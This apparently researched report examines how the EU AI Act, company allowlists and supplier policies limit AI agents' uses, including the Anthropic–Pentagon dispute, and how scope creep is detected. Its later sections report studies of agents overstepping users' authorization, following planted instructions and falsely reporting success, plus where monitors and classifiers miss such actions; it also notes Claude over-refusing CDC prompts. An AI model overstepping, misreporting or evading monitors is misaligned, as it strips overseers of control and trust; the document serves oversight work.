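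The consultation gives only weak support for leaving the list unchanged. Around 20% of the 547 responses called for new uses, broader uses or new areas. The Commission says a substantial number of respondents found the list adequate, but that number includes those who did not comment on the question. Many member states saw no need for a change, mainly because they thought it was too early to judge.

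### How the list can change

The European Commission can add a use to Annex III by a delegated act, a measure that it adopts itself under powers that Parliament and the Council have given it. The use must fall within one of the eight existing areas and pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least equal to that of the uses already listed. To remove a use, the Commission must show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removal would not reduce people's overall protection. The Commission can also change the exceptions in Article 6(3).

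Some of the gaps respondents named could meet these conditions. They pointed out that Annex III does not clearly cover AI for screening tenants, and they wanted to add debt collection. Both seem close enough to the area of essential services that the Commission might add them without new legislation if it had evidence of serious harm. For now it has promised to monitor them.

A delegated act could not add a general-purpose agent to the list, because "an agent with a browser, a mailbox and a code interpreter" isn't a use and doesn't belong to any of the eight areas. The Commission could add particular things that agents do, one at a time, as long as they fell within those areas. An agent that wrecked a company's files might do expensive damage, but it would also fail the second condition unless the damage threatened someone's health, safety or rights.

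The Commission does not have to review the areas until 2 August 2028, eight months after the duties for Annex III uses begin. The Act requires a demonstrable risk comparable with those on the list to justify a change, which is reasonable protection against additions based only on novelty or public concern. But unlisted uses bring no duty to register or keep logs, so they tend to produce the least evidence of risk. The Commission has asked national authorities to look out for systems that fall within an area but match no listed use, which may help once enforcement starts.

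### How long one gap took to close

The ban on "nudification" apps, which generate sexual images of real people without their consent, gives some idea of how quickly the EU can correct a list. The ban belongs to the Act's list of prohibited practices in Article 5, not to Annex III, and legislators have to pass a new law to amend Article 5.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 with eight prohibitions, none of which covered the apps. Two of them concern manipulation and exploitation, but the European Commission concluded that they did not apply because the apps don't manipulate their victims into harmful behaviour. The Commission had found incidents involving such images in data up to May 2025. In November 2025 it proposed amendments now known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, but it mentioned no new prohibition in its summary of the main changes. In the yearly review of 20 May 2026, it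 still described a "potential regulatory gap".

Parliament and the Council closed the gap nine days later by adopting the amendments, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The European Commission's *AI Act* page now lists the apps as the ninth prohibited practice. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, which was 28 months after the Act entered into force and about 18 months after the end of the period the review examined.

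This is fairly quick for EU legislation, but the circumstances were unusually favourable because the harm was easy to recognise and an amending law was already under negotiation. A use of agents whose victims don't know about it would have neither advantage. A delegated act could be faster than a new law, though, if the use fell within an existing area of Annex III. The first yearly review led to further monitoring rather than an addition to the annex, so it offers no example of this.

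Providers may also find it harder to avoid the new ban by describing their intentions differently, because the ban, as the Commission summarises it, covers systems that generate the forbidden material. A similar rule for staff ranking would be much cruder, because employers may lawfully use AI to evaluate workers if they meet the requirements.

### The wait until December 2027

The duties for Annex III uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus delayed them by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027. It delayed the duties for AI in regulated products by twelve months, to 2 August 2028. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) observes that industry received the rigorous guidance it had been asking for in the same week that the deadlines moved.

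Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows the EU's harmonised standards can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. European Parliament Research reports that they published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, in October 2026. The others were still in development.

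Some agents may avoid the duties for longer. The European Commission explains that the Act covers high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after a cut-off date, which is still 2 August 2026 in the draft guidelines. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes. A manager who types a new request does not change an agent's design, but a supplier that replaces the underlying model will have to decide whether this changes the design significantly.

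From December 2027, certain organisations will also have to assess an Annex III system's effects on people's fundamental rights before deploying it. Uuk reports that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template for these assessments until 15 January 2027. Organisations will have to update an assessment if relevant elements change during use, so an agent that moves from one kind of staff evaluation to another could require an update. The help-desk agent would have no assessment to update, because the department bought it to summarise tickets.

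## Whether company allowlists hold in practice

The IT department can forbid the ranking now, before the EU's duties apply, by making "summarising help-desk tickets" the only entry on its own allowlist. A company can change such a list in an afternoon, and it controls the accounts, network and software that the agent needs. A closed list should therefore be most likely to constrain a general-purpose agent inside a company.

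### Products, uses and actions

Companies call at least three different things an allowlist.

| What the list approves | Example entry | Usual enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Products | The help-desk agent from one named supplier | Software that blocks other products |
| Uses of a product | Summarising help-desk tickets | Instructions to staff |
| Actions of an agent | Read tickets, but send nothing | Tool permissions |

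A company can enforce a list of approved products by refusing to buy other licences, blocking other suppliers' websites and preventing staff from installing their programs. An employee can still use an unapproved product through a personal account on a phone, but that takes deliberate effort. Tool permissions enforce a list of approved actions more directly, by blocking any tool call that isn't on the list.

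A list of uses depends mainly on people following instructions. The company can also tell the agent to refuse rankings, or have a second model screen requests. Both measures help, but the agent or the second model has to infer a request's purpose from its wording, which the manager can change.

Companies can easily mistake approving a product for approving a use, because a product's name often suggests what it is for. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents that can do general-purpose work. Anthropic advertises Claude Code as a coding agent, but the index includes it because it can do many other tasks by writing code. A company that approves Claude Code "for programmers" therefore gives them a general-purpose agent.

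### From request to renewal

The details of approval vary between companies, but a typical one goes roughly like this:

1. An employee requests a product and describes the purpose, the data and the people who will use it.
2. Security, privacy and legal staff review the supplier and the risks of the proposed use.
3. They refuse the request, approve it, or approve it with conditions, such as a human check of the output.
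4. Someone enters the use in a register, with an owner and a date for renewal.
5. The owner renews the approval on that date, or earlier if the product, data or purpose changes.

The early steps work reasonably well for agents, because an employee who wants a new product usually needs the company to buy or install it. Early renewal is the weak point, because the manager who asks for a ranking needs no new product and so has no practical reason to file a request.

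A product can also change while its allowlist entry stays the same. Staufer and colleagues note that ChatGPT and Perplexity, both released in 2022, gained agentic features later. A company that approved either one as a chatbot may now have an agent under the same name. According to the Index, ChatGPT has a single interface for everything from answering questions to acting on websites, so users may not expect a request to have consequences outside the chat.

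The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, put Anthropic's model Claude through a much heavier approval process. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Department, describes the stages. The Department cleared Anthropic for classified work after 18 months of vetting. The Department and the government's procurement agency then authorised Claude for sensitive unclassified data. Before anyone may use a new model from Anthropic operationally, the Department and the cloud companies that host the model test it.

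This approval handles product changes well, because each new model triggers new tests. But the tests can't show what the Department will use the model for afterwards. Anthropic limited those uses in a contract, and those limits later caused the lawsuit.

### Why breaches are hard to count

It is hard to measure how often employees ignore these lists. A survey can ask employees whether they use unapproved AI tools, but some won't know which tools their employer has approved, and others won't admit to using unapproved ones. Software that logs network traffic can count visits to unapproved AI websites, but it misses visits made on personal phones. The firms that sell this software benefit from publishing alarming counts, so their figures call for extra caution.

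Traffic logs and surveys mainly test whether employees use only approved products. If a manager uses the approved help-desk agent for an unapproved purpose, such as ranking technicians, the log shows a visit to an approved tool, and the manager can truthfully say in a survey that they use no unapproved software.

Adoption figures don't show whether company allowlists hold in practice either. Staufer and colleagues cite a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. They warn that such reports are prone to hype and conflicts of interest. Even if the figure is right, it shows only how many companies might need rules for agents.

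A company needs records of what people asked an approved product to do before it can count unapproved uses. Twelve of the 30 agents in the Index offer no usage monitoring, or only notify users who reach a usage limit. For many of the agents sold to businesses, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public information whether a customer can monitor individual runs. A company may therefore record few breaches because its staff follow the rules or because it cannot see what they do.

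### How OpenAI stopped approving uses one by one

Suppliers have also tried to approve uses in advance. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) goes back to February 2021, when OpenAI sold access to its models mainly to developers building applications on them. In one of the first entries, OpenAI clarified that developers could not build tools that generate tweets or Instagram posts. Later that year, it added detailed case-by-case requirements and edited its lists of disallowed uses and uses it would almost always approve.

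This system lasted less than two years. In October 2022 OpenAI let developers go ahead without waiting for approval, as long as they submitted their applications and followed its policies. Two weeks later it stopped requiring them to register applications. It said it would look for violations through automated and manual monitoring instead.

OpenAI gave no reason in the changelog, but scale was probably part of it. Three weeks after dropping registration, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which lets anyone try a new use by typing a request, without building an application for a reviewer to assess.

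OpenAI has kept or restored an approval requirement for a small group of customers. Under the policy that took effect on 20 November 2026, customers need OpenAI's review and approval to use its services for national security, intelligence or law enforcement. OpenAI can also exempt specific partners from some of its other prohibitions. Each exemption covers only the approved partner, use and conditions, so it is an allowlist entry. OpenAI can handle these cases individually because such customers are few and the stakes justify negotiating with each one.

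### Why suppliers list what they forbid

For everyone else, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish lists that mostly name forbidden uses. This is the opposite of an allowlist, because a use that isn't on the list is allowed unless another rule forbids it.

A company that sells a general-purpose system has good reasons to list prohibited uses rather than approved ones. It can't list every legitimate use, and each omission would lose it a sale or require a review. Customers might also take a listed use as a sign that the company had tested the system for it. Harmful uses are easier to describe in advance, and many, such as fraud and malware, are already illegal. However, any harmful use that nobody thought of is allowed by default.

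Mixing permissions into a list of prohibitions can also confuse people. Anthropic's old rules on law enforcement had exceptions for back-office and analytical tools, and the company found that these occasionally made it unclear which uses it permitted. It rewrote the rules without changing what they allowed.

However, the three policies contain more than prohibitions. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has a trigger list much like Annex III, with eleven areas in which an AI recommendation about an individual is high-risk. These include credit, housing and employment, and the employment entry covers evaluating a worker's performance. OpenAI allows high-stakes actions in sensitive areas only if a human reviews them. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has a similar rule for automated decisions that harm people's rights.

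The table below shows how each company's policy would apply to the ranking if the help-desk agent ran on that company's model. The middle column is an interpretation of the policies' wording, since none of them mentions such a case.

| Supplier | Does the policy forbid the ranking? | What it requires if the ranking affects someone's pay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No, but it is probably a high-risk use | A qualified person reviews it first, and the technician learns that AI was involved |
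| OpenAI | Possibly, if it counts as profiling | A human reviews the action |
| Google | Possibly, if it counts as monitoring people without consent | A human supervises the decision |

Even Anthropic's fairly specific rule has exemptions the manager could use. It exempts internal analysis that isn't the final recommendation, and the use of a fixed formula where the model makes no judgement about the person. A manager who asked the agent only to sort technicians by average repair time could plausibly claim the second exemption.

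The suppliers would also find it hard to notice a breach, although all three monitor their services for misuse. Anthropic may restrict or suspend a customer's access, and its software can block some outputs as they appear. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page describes a mix of automated systems and human review. A request for ransomware is suspicious in itself, but a supplier would struggle to tell whether a qualified person reviewed a ranking, because the review would happen in the manager's office after the agent has finished.

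Anthropic's policy explicitly makes users responsible for ensuring that the agents they build or deploy follow its rules, including when those agents act through tools and browsers. Google's policy, last modified in December 2024, mostly describes content that people may not generate or distribute, so it gives less guidance on what an agent may do.

These policies may matter more in Europe than the companies intended, because the Commission's draft guidelines treat them as evidence of a system's intended purpose. A supplier that sets conditions for using its system to evaluate workers hasn't excluded that use, so a finished general-purpose assistant sold under such a policy could count as high-risk.

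### What makers of agents disclose about limits

A customer could still enforce its own list if the agent came with suitable controls and documents explaining them. Staufer and colleagues looked for both in public documents and demonstrations up to the end of 2025, and gave the companies four weeks to correct their findings. They recorded 45 fields of information for each of 30 agents. Eight of those fields covered safety, evaluation and social impact, and 135 of the 240 entries in them were empty.

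| Type of agent | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|
| Business workflow agents | 66% |
| Browser agents | 60% |
| Chat assistants with tools | 44% |

Business agents did worst, even though the companies that run them are the most likely to need an allowlist. Developers market 11 of the 30 agents for automating work in departments such as human resources, sales and IT support, where a small change in the task can turn a routine use into a high-risk one.

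Staufer and colleagues found no documented guardrails for nine agents. Makers of eight agents say they restrict the tools or actions available. Consumer products more often have built-in limits, while companies that sell kits for building agents tend to offer customers guardrails as optional modules. Twenty agents have a documented way to pause or stop them, but four that can run on their own do not. On some business platforms, a customer can only stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment.

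A control may exist even if its field is empty. Staufer and colleagues didn't test the agents, only four of the companies sent substantive comments, and some business suppliers may give customers details that they don't publish. The products have surely changed since 2025 as well. But a buyer who has to approve an agent based on public documents alone would often have little information.

Both companies can also fail to take responsibility for setting limits. As the Index points out, the supplier of a kit can't foresee every use and the customer can't inspect the model, so each could reasonably assume that the other had set the limits.

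### The two uses Anthropic refused to allow

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense is an unusually well-documented case of a customer rejecting a supplier's limits. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) lists intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation among their uses.

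The Department had looser terms than ordinary customers. It could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations. The terms always forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address.

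Zeale quotes the Department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denying any interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. The Department objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations it could carry out. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that such control makes it uncertain whether a critical system will be available. The statement comes from an advocacy group that supports the government's position.

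This objection has some force. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told the Department at a December 2025 meeting to call them in real time if it needed an exception to either limit. A company that approves uses for its own staff can handle exceptions that way, but a military commander could hardly wait for a supplier's approval.

### Who could have seen a breach

Only the Department could have reliably checked whether it was keeping to the two limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the limits were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them. Anthropic couldn't read the Department's prompts. The version of Claude for national security customers scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores, and the scoring software couldn't block anything.

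Press accounts made the limits sound stronger. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had also built safeguards into its models. This is partly compatible with the court's findings, which concern the usage policy, because Anthropic trains Claude to follow human values and intentions, and training can make a model refuse some requests. But a tendency to refuse is not the same as a rule that software applies to every request.

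Anthropic seems to have learned about at least one sensitive use indirectly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises media reports in the court record that the company had raised concerns with the defence contractor Palantir about its technology's role in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Department that the company had no objection to that use, but the Department still cited the episode as a reason for distrust. A supplier that can't observe how a customer uses its product has to ask, and in this case asking contributed to the customer's distrust.

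Limits that are too strict are much easier to notice than limits that are too loose, because people complain when software blocks legitimate work but have less incentive to report a forbidden request that succeeds. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic heard about the problem and worked with the agency and other companies to fix it.

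### What happened when the customer rejected the limits

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke a law that could compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the label and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

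Agencies carried out the order quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude the same day, and the procurement agency suspended Anthropic's models on a platform it runs for other agencies. Within a week, the models were unavailable at the Treasury, and leaders at Homeland Security had ordered firewall blocks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorise Claude.

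Anthropic's two limits on use and the ban on Claude applied to much the same software, but only the ban could be enforced by cutting off access. An agency could close accounts and block addresses without learning what anyone did with Claude. Enforcing the limits would have required someone to examine individual uses.

The Defense Department preferred the broader ban for a similar reason. According to Bot Mutiny, the appeals court accepted that Hegseth could cut all ties with Anthropic to avoid "a granular inquiry into every possible use of Claude" by contractors. But even a product ban is hard to apply to contractors, because some of their products have Claude built in or were made with its help. The Department allowed 180 days to remove Claude.

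The ban on the product was also less firm than it first seemed. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model it was making available for cyber defence. According to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, NASA and the National Security Agency soon began deploying it. Software can quickly block a product that is taken off the list, but officials can change the list just as quickly if they want the product back.

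### What the courts disagreed about

The two courts that reviewed the government's actions reached different results under different laws. In August, the California court set aside the label under one procurement law and held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. It also stressed that the Department is free to choose another supplier. In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate label under a broader law (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The Pentagon could therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and keep Anthropic's products out of defence work. The August ruling also remained in effect (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

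The courts emphasised different facts about the supplier's control. The California court found that Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once the Department has deployed it. The appeals court reasoned that the Department will want newer versions, and that Anthropic could train them with limits the Department hasn't accepted. Both descriptions seem right. A supplier that can't enforce a use limit depends on the customer's good faith, but a customer with urgent work may see a supplier that can enforce one as a danger.

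Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought the law covered deceptive sabotage, not a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. If she is right, suppliers may offer weaker limits to powerful customers. The published policies don't yet show this. OpenAI still bars national security customers from using its tools for mass domestic surveillance and requires them to preserve human judgement over the use of force, though it doesn't explain in its policy how it would detect a breach on a classified network.

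Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

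### Where a closed list has a better chance

Few customers can retaliate against a supplier as a government can, and an ordinary company has more control over its own staff than Anthropic had over the Pentagon. Defenders of allowlists could also point to narrower products, such as the HubSpot Breeze agents described by Staufer and colleagues, which companies set up from templates. These agents work mostly with internal databases and business tools, and tool permissions and user roles limit what they can do. By default a person has to approve their actions, but agents that start automatically can run without approval.

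A bank or hospital could go further. For example, a hospital could give its doctors a program that turns a recorded consultation into a draft note for the patient's file. Doctors couldn't type other requests into it, and it could write to only one field of one record. A list whose only entry is "drafting consultation notes" would probably hold, because the product list, the use list and the action list would be nearly the same. The hospital would also have the recordings and notes, so it could check a sample of them, which Anthropic could not do with the Department's prompts.

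Regulated firms have stronger reasons to build agents this way, since they already have to keep records and answer to inspectors. But a product's design doesn't prove that its limits hold in daily use, and the Index didn't test how Breeze agents behave once customers have configured them. Even if the hospital's list held perfectly, that would be mainly because the agent has no text box. If the hospital later added one so that doctors could ask questions about their notes, a department head could use it to ask which doctor has the slowest consultations.

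## How scope creep is detected

The department head's question about slow doctors would probably leave a record in the hospital's logs, but someone would have to look for it. Organisations can check fairly easily which AI systems and tools people use. To notice that people are using a familiar tool for a new purpose, they usually have to look at what people asked it to do, which takes more work and intrudes on staff privacy.

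### Systems that nobody registered

A basic check compares the register of approved AI with the AI that is actually in use:

1. The security team collects traces of AI systems, such as the AI services that office computers contact, installed programs, invoices, and the access keys that let other software use a model.
2. It matches each trace to an entry in the register.
3. It asks whoever runs an unmatched system to register it or remove it.

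The check needs a reasonably complete register and control over the organisation's devices and network. It can find an agent that a department bought from its own budget without telling anyone. Like traffic logs, it misses personal phones and new uses of approved products. It also misses agent features that a supplier adds to a registered product.

### New tools, data sources and users

An organisation can also save a copy of an agent's settings on the day of approval and have software compare that copy with the current settings. *AI System Safety & Loss of Control*, a practitioner's guide to risk controls, recommends listing an agent's approved tools in the register and reassessing the agent whenever someone adds a tool or widens a permission. Its companion guide, *Scope Creep & Deployment Beyond Intended Use*, also recommends reassessing a system when it gets new types of data, a new group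 of users, a new channel or a substantially different model.

Such alerts take little effort to run and are rarely wrong, because a setting has either changed or it hasn't. They suit cases where the organisation gives a system a new purpose. If someone gave the human resources department access to the help-desk agent, the IT department would know the same day. But the manager who wants a ranking already has access, and the agent already has the tickets, so no setting would change. The companion guide also counts a new use of the system's output as a reason to reassess, but settings files don't record how a manager uses that output.

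Broad permissions make these alerts less useful, because an agent that may run any program can do new things without a new tool. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of the coding agent's active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets it run some commands without asking. Many of these rules permitted almost any program.

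### Comparing tool calls with a baseline

An agent may start to use its tools differently even when its settings stay the same. To detect this, an organisation counts the agent's calls to each tool during a period when people have checked that its work was in scope. It then repeats the count each week and raises an alert if the mix of tools has changed too much.

One measure of the change is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new mix of tool calls from the old. It is the sum over all tools of *p* × ln(*p* ÷ *q*), where *q* is a tool's share of calls in the baseline and *p* is its share now. Using the natural logarithm, ln, gives the result in nats. The divergence is zero if the two mixes are identical, and it grows as the new mix becomes more surprising to someone who expected the old one.

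Suppose the help-desk agent, which can now draft and send replies, starts to send far more of them. The shares here are illustrative.

| Tool call | Old share (*q*) | New share (*p*) | *p* × ln(*p* ÷ *q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read tickets | 70% | 50% | −0.168 |
| Draft a reply | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Send a reply | 5% | 25% | +0.402 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.234 |

The divergence is about 0.23 nats. With three tools and 100 calls, chance alone would produce an average of only about 0.01 nats, so this change is probably real. The formula fails if the agent calls a tool that is missing from the baseline, because *q* is then zero, so such a call should trigger a separate alert.

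Now suppose the manager asks for the ranking just after the agent has read the week's tickets for its summary. The agent writes the ranking without any more tool calls, so the shares are still 70%, 25% and 5%. Every *p* ÷ *q* is 1, and ln(1) is 0, so the divergence is zero. If the manager asked separately and the agent made ten extra reads on top of 1,000 calls, the divergence would be about 0.00002 nats, far too small to distinguish from chance.

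More detailed logs can help detect scope creep. In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) proposes tracking the order of an agent's calls and the details it supplies to each tool, as well as how often it uses each one. A manager's request for last quarter's tickets would then stand out, because the summary only ever needs one week of them. Rath's method uses the first 20 interactions as a baseline, combines twelve measures into a stability score, and raises an alarm when the score stays low for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions. It would therefore probably miss a single request like the manager's. Rath tested the method only on simulated workflows, so its false-alarm rate in a real office is unknown.

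Tool logs are more useful when an agent adds steps. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that creates a poll, learns from the tool's response that the same person has created seven others, and retrieves those old records although the task doesn't need them. *OverAct* (2026) measures this kind of excess by comparing the tools an agent called with the smallest set that the user's words required. This doesn't require a second model to judge the agent, but somebody has to work out the smallest set for each task, which is feasible for a benchmark but laborious for an assistant that gets new kinds of request every day. *OverAct* also cautions that some users would have wanted the extra steps.

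### Classifying tasks by purpose

To notice the ranking, a monitoring system has to read the request or the answer. A second language model can do this:

1. The organisation turns its approved-use list into categories, such as "summarises faults", "drafts a reply", "evaluates staff" and "unclear".
2. The model reads each task, preferably with some of the surrounding conversation, and picks a category.
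3. Software sends any task in a forbidden or unclear category to a human reviewer.
4. People label a random sample of tasks themselves, to measure how often the model is wrong.

Requests need to be classified in context because people write to assistants in fragments. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified requests to Microsoft's Copilot Chat with a model that also received three other prompts from the same conversation, since it could not interpret a message like "give me 10 more" alone.

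The main problem is that breaches are usually rare, so even a good classifier raises mostly false alarms. For example, suppose an organisation's agents receive 100,000 tasks, of which 0.5% are out of scope. A classifier that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would produce 475 correct flags and 1,990 false alarms.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of scope | 475 | 25 | 500 |
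| In scope | 1,990 | 97,510 | 99,500 |
| Total | 2,465 | 97,535 | 100,000 |

Only 475 of the 2,465 alarms are correct, or about one in five. The classifier labels 98% of all tasks correctly, but a program that never raised an alarm would score 99.5%, because only 0.5% of the tasks are out of scope. If 5% were out of scope, about 71% of the same classifier's alarms would be correct. A test with many breaches therefore overstates how reliable a classifier's alarms will be in an office where most people follow the rules.

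In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven published evaluations from research on agents that follow planted instructions. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. They calculated that if only 2% of sessions contained a successful attack, one of their own detectors, which caught 77% of attacks, would raise about twelve false alerts for every true one.

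That detector did even worse when the harmless sessions resembled attacks: only 3.9% of its alerts were right. An approved use can resemble a forbidden one at the help desk too, since a summary of one technician's unresolved faults is similar to an evaluation. The detector also did badly with unfamiliar tools. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools it knew, the share of harmless sessions it flagged rose from 19% to 66%. An organisation that gives its agents new tools may therefore need to retrain or at least retest its detector.

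Alert thresholds can reduce the work but may hide breaches. The companion guide suggests investigating when, for example, more than 5% of a week's queries fall outside the approved topics, since a single stray query may be noise. In the worked example, the classifier flags just under 2.5% of tasks, so this alert would never go off despite 500 breaches. A percentage threshold is reasonable for a public chatbot whose users are gradually finding a new use for it, but it is a poor way to catch one manager using the agent to evaluate eight people.

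### How well classifiers recognise real purposes

AI companies already classify, on a large scale, what people use their products for. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system Anthropic built for this. One model summarises the task in each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and a model then names the groups and sorts them into a hierarchy. On 19,476 synthetic conversations, Clio recovered the correct categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so cost is not a serious obstacle.

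Others have since applied such methods to real use. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin et al., 2025) used Clio to study work tasks in millions of conversations with Claude. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025) classified a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations, and Counts and colleagues analysed about 5.5 million Copilot sessions. These studies show that an organisation could get a decent overview of what its staff do with AI.

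The methods in these two studies are less reliable for judging a particular task. In *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026), a classifier's labels matched human labels in 83.9% of 1,600 real sessions. Most disagreements involved opening messages that were short or ambiguous or had several purposes. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) used a model to sort 177,000 agent tools by the occupational task they serve. Human validators who hadn't seen the model's answers agreed with it on 74% of a sample of tools.

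Some of the disagreement comes from the categories, because people don't always agree with one another either. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two sets of labels agree no more than chance would predict and 1 if they agree perfectly. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on the ChatGPT study, reports that the human annotators who labelled the study's test conversations by topic reached a kappa of only 0.46, on a small sample of 149 conversations.

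*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model's labels agreed with the human consensus at a kappa of 0.70 on a conversation's subject area, but only 0.57 on the user's intent. This suggests that scope creep may be hard to detect at the help desk, where the summary and the ranking have the same subject and differ only in intent.

Giving each conversation a single label can also hide a second purpose. Counts and colleagues detected an average of 1.68 work activities per conversation in users' goals. If a manager asks for the weekly summary and adds "and who was slowest?", a classifier that must choose one category may well record only the summary.

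None of these studies tried to separate approved uses from forbidden ones, so their error rates can't be read directly as false alarm rates. But the 2% in the worked example is not especially pessimistic. A classifier that mislabels 16% of tasks would wrongly flag 2% of them if one in eight of its mistakes was labeling a permitted task as forbidden.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether software can recognise an agent that oversteps its user's request. The researchers gave 286 tasks to agents built on four models. For each task, they wrote down the user's instruction, what would count as finishing it, and specific actions that would go beyond it. In one task, the agent may consult a programming forum but not post there from the user's account.

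The agents took at least one of these forbidden actions in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. In matched pairs, ordinary pressures in the task led to overstepping more often (23.5%) than planted malicious instructions did (17.6%). These rates probably overstate how often agents overstep in offices, because Zhang and colleagues built the tasks from 44 real cases in which agents had overstepped.

Zhang and colleagues had a model read the record of each run, together with evidence of what had changed in the files and services, and look for a list of forbidden actions. A person who labelled 100 runs without seeing the model's answers agreed with it on 97. This result is encouraging, but the researchers acknowledge that their method misses any way of exceeding the instruction that is not on the list.

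A company that has to stop an agent in time can't prepare such a list for every request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that judges an agent's riskier actions before they happen. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway its judgment. A quick first stage flags doubtful actions, and a slower second stage re-examines those.

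| | Harmless calls blocked (of 10,000) | Overstepping actions missed (of 52) |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but increases the number of misses. If a purpose classifier had the same error rates as the two stages together, it would catch 415 of the 500 breaches in the worked example and raise 398 false alarms, so about half its alarms would be right, a large improvement. However, Anthropic measured these rates on a coding agent's actions, and 52 is a small sample. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a separate test with deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which the classifier missed 81% of the actions that went too far.

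The classifier would not stop the ranking in any case, because it automatically allows tools that only read.

### What human reviewers can find

Reviewers can read a random sample of tasks, including the answers, and compare each with the register entry. This requires complete records and reviewers who know the work well enough to tell a summary from an evaluation. Its main advantage is that reviewers may notice a kind of misuse that nobody wrote a category for.

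Random sampling finds common problems quickly but usually misses rare ones. If 0.5% of tasks are out of scope, a random sample of 200 has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 600 has a 95% chance. But if the ranking is the only breach among 100,000 tasks, a sample of 600 has a 0.6% chance of including it.

Reviewers find far more breaches by reading tasks that a classifier has flagged than by sampling at random. In the worked example, one in five flagged tasks is out of scope, compared with one in 200 overall. Reviewers should still sample unflagged tasks to estimate what the classifier misses. The sample must be large, because only about one in 3,900 unflagged tasks in the example is a breach.

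The choice of detector affects how many cases a review finds. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that report success after failing at a task. For the same amount of human review, simple classifiers trained on text from similar tasks found four to eight times as many of these cases as the best language model acting as a judge. The advantage might not hold for detecting changes of purpose, but an organisation could test a simple classifier before paying to run a large model on everything.

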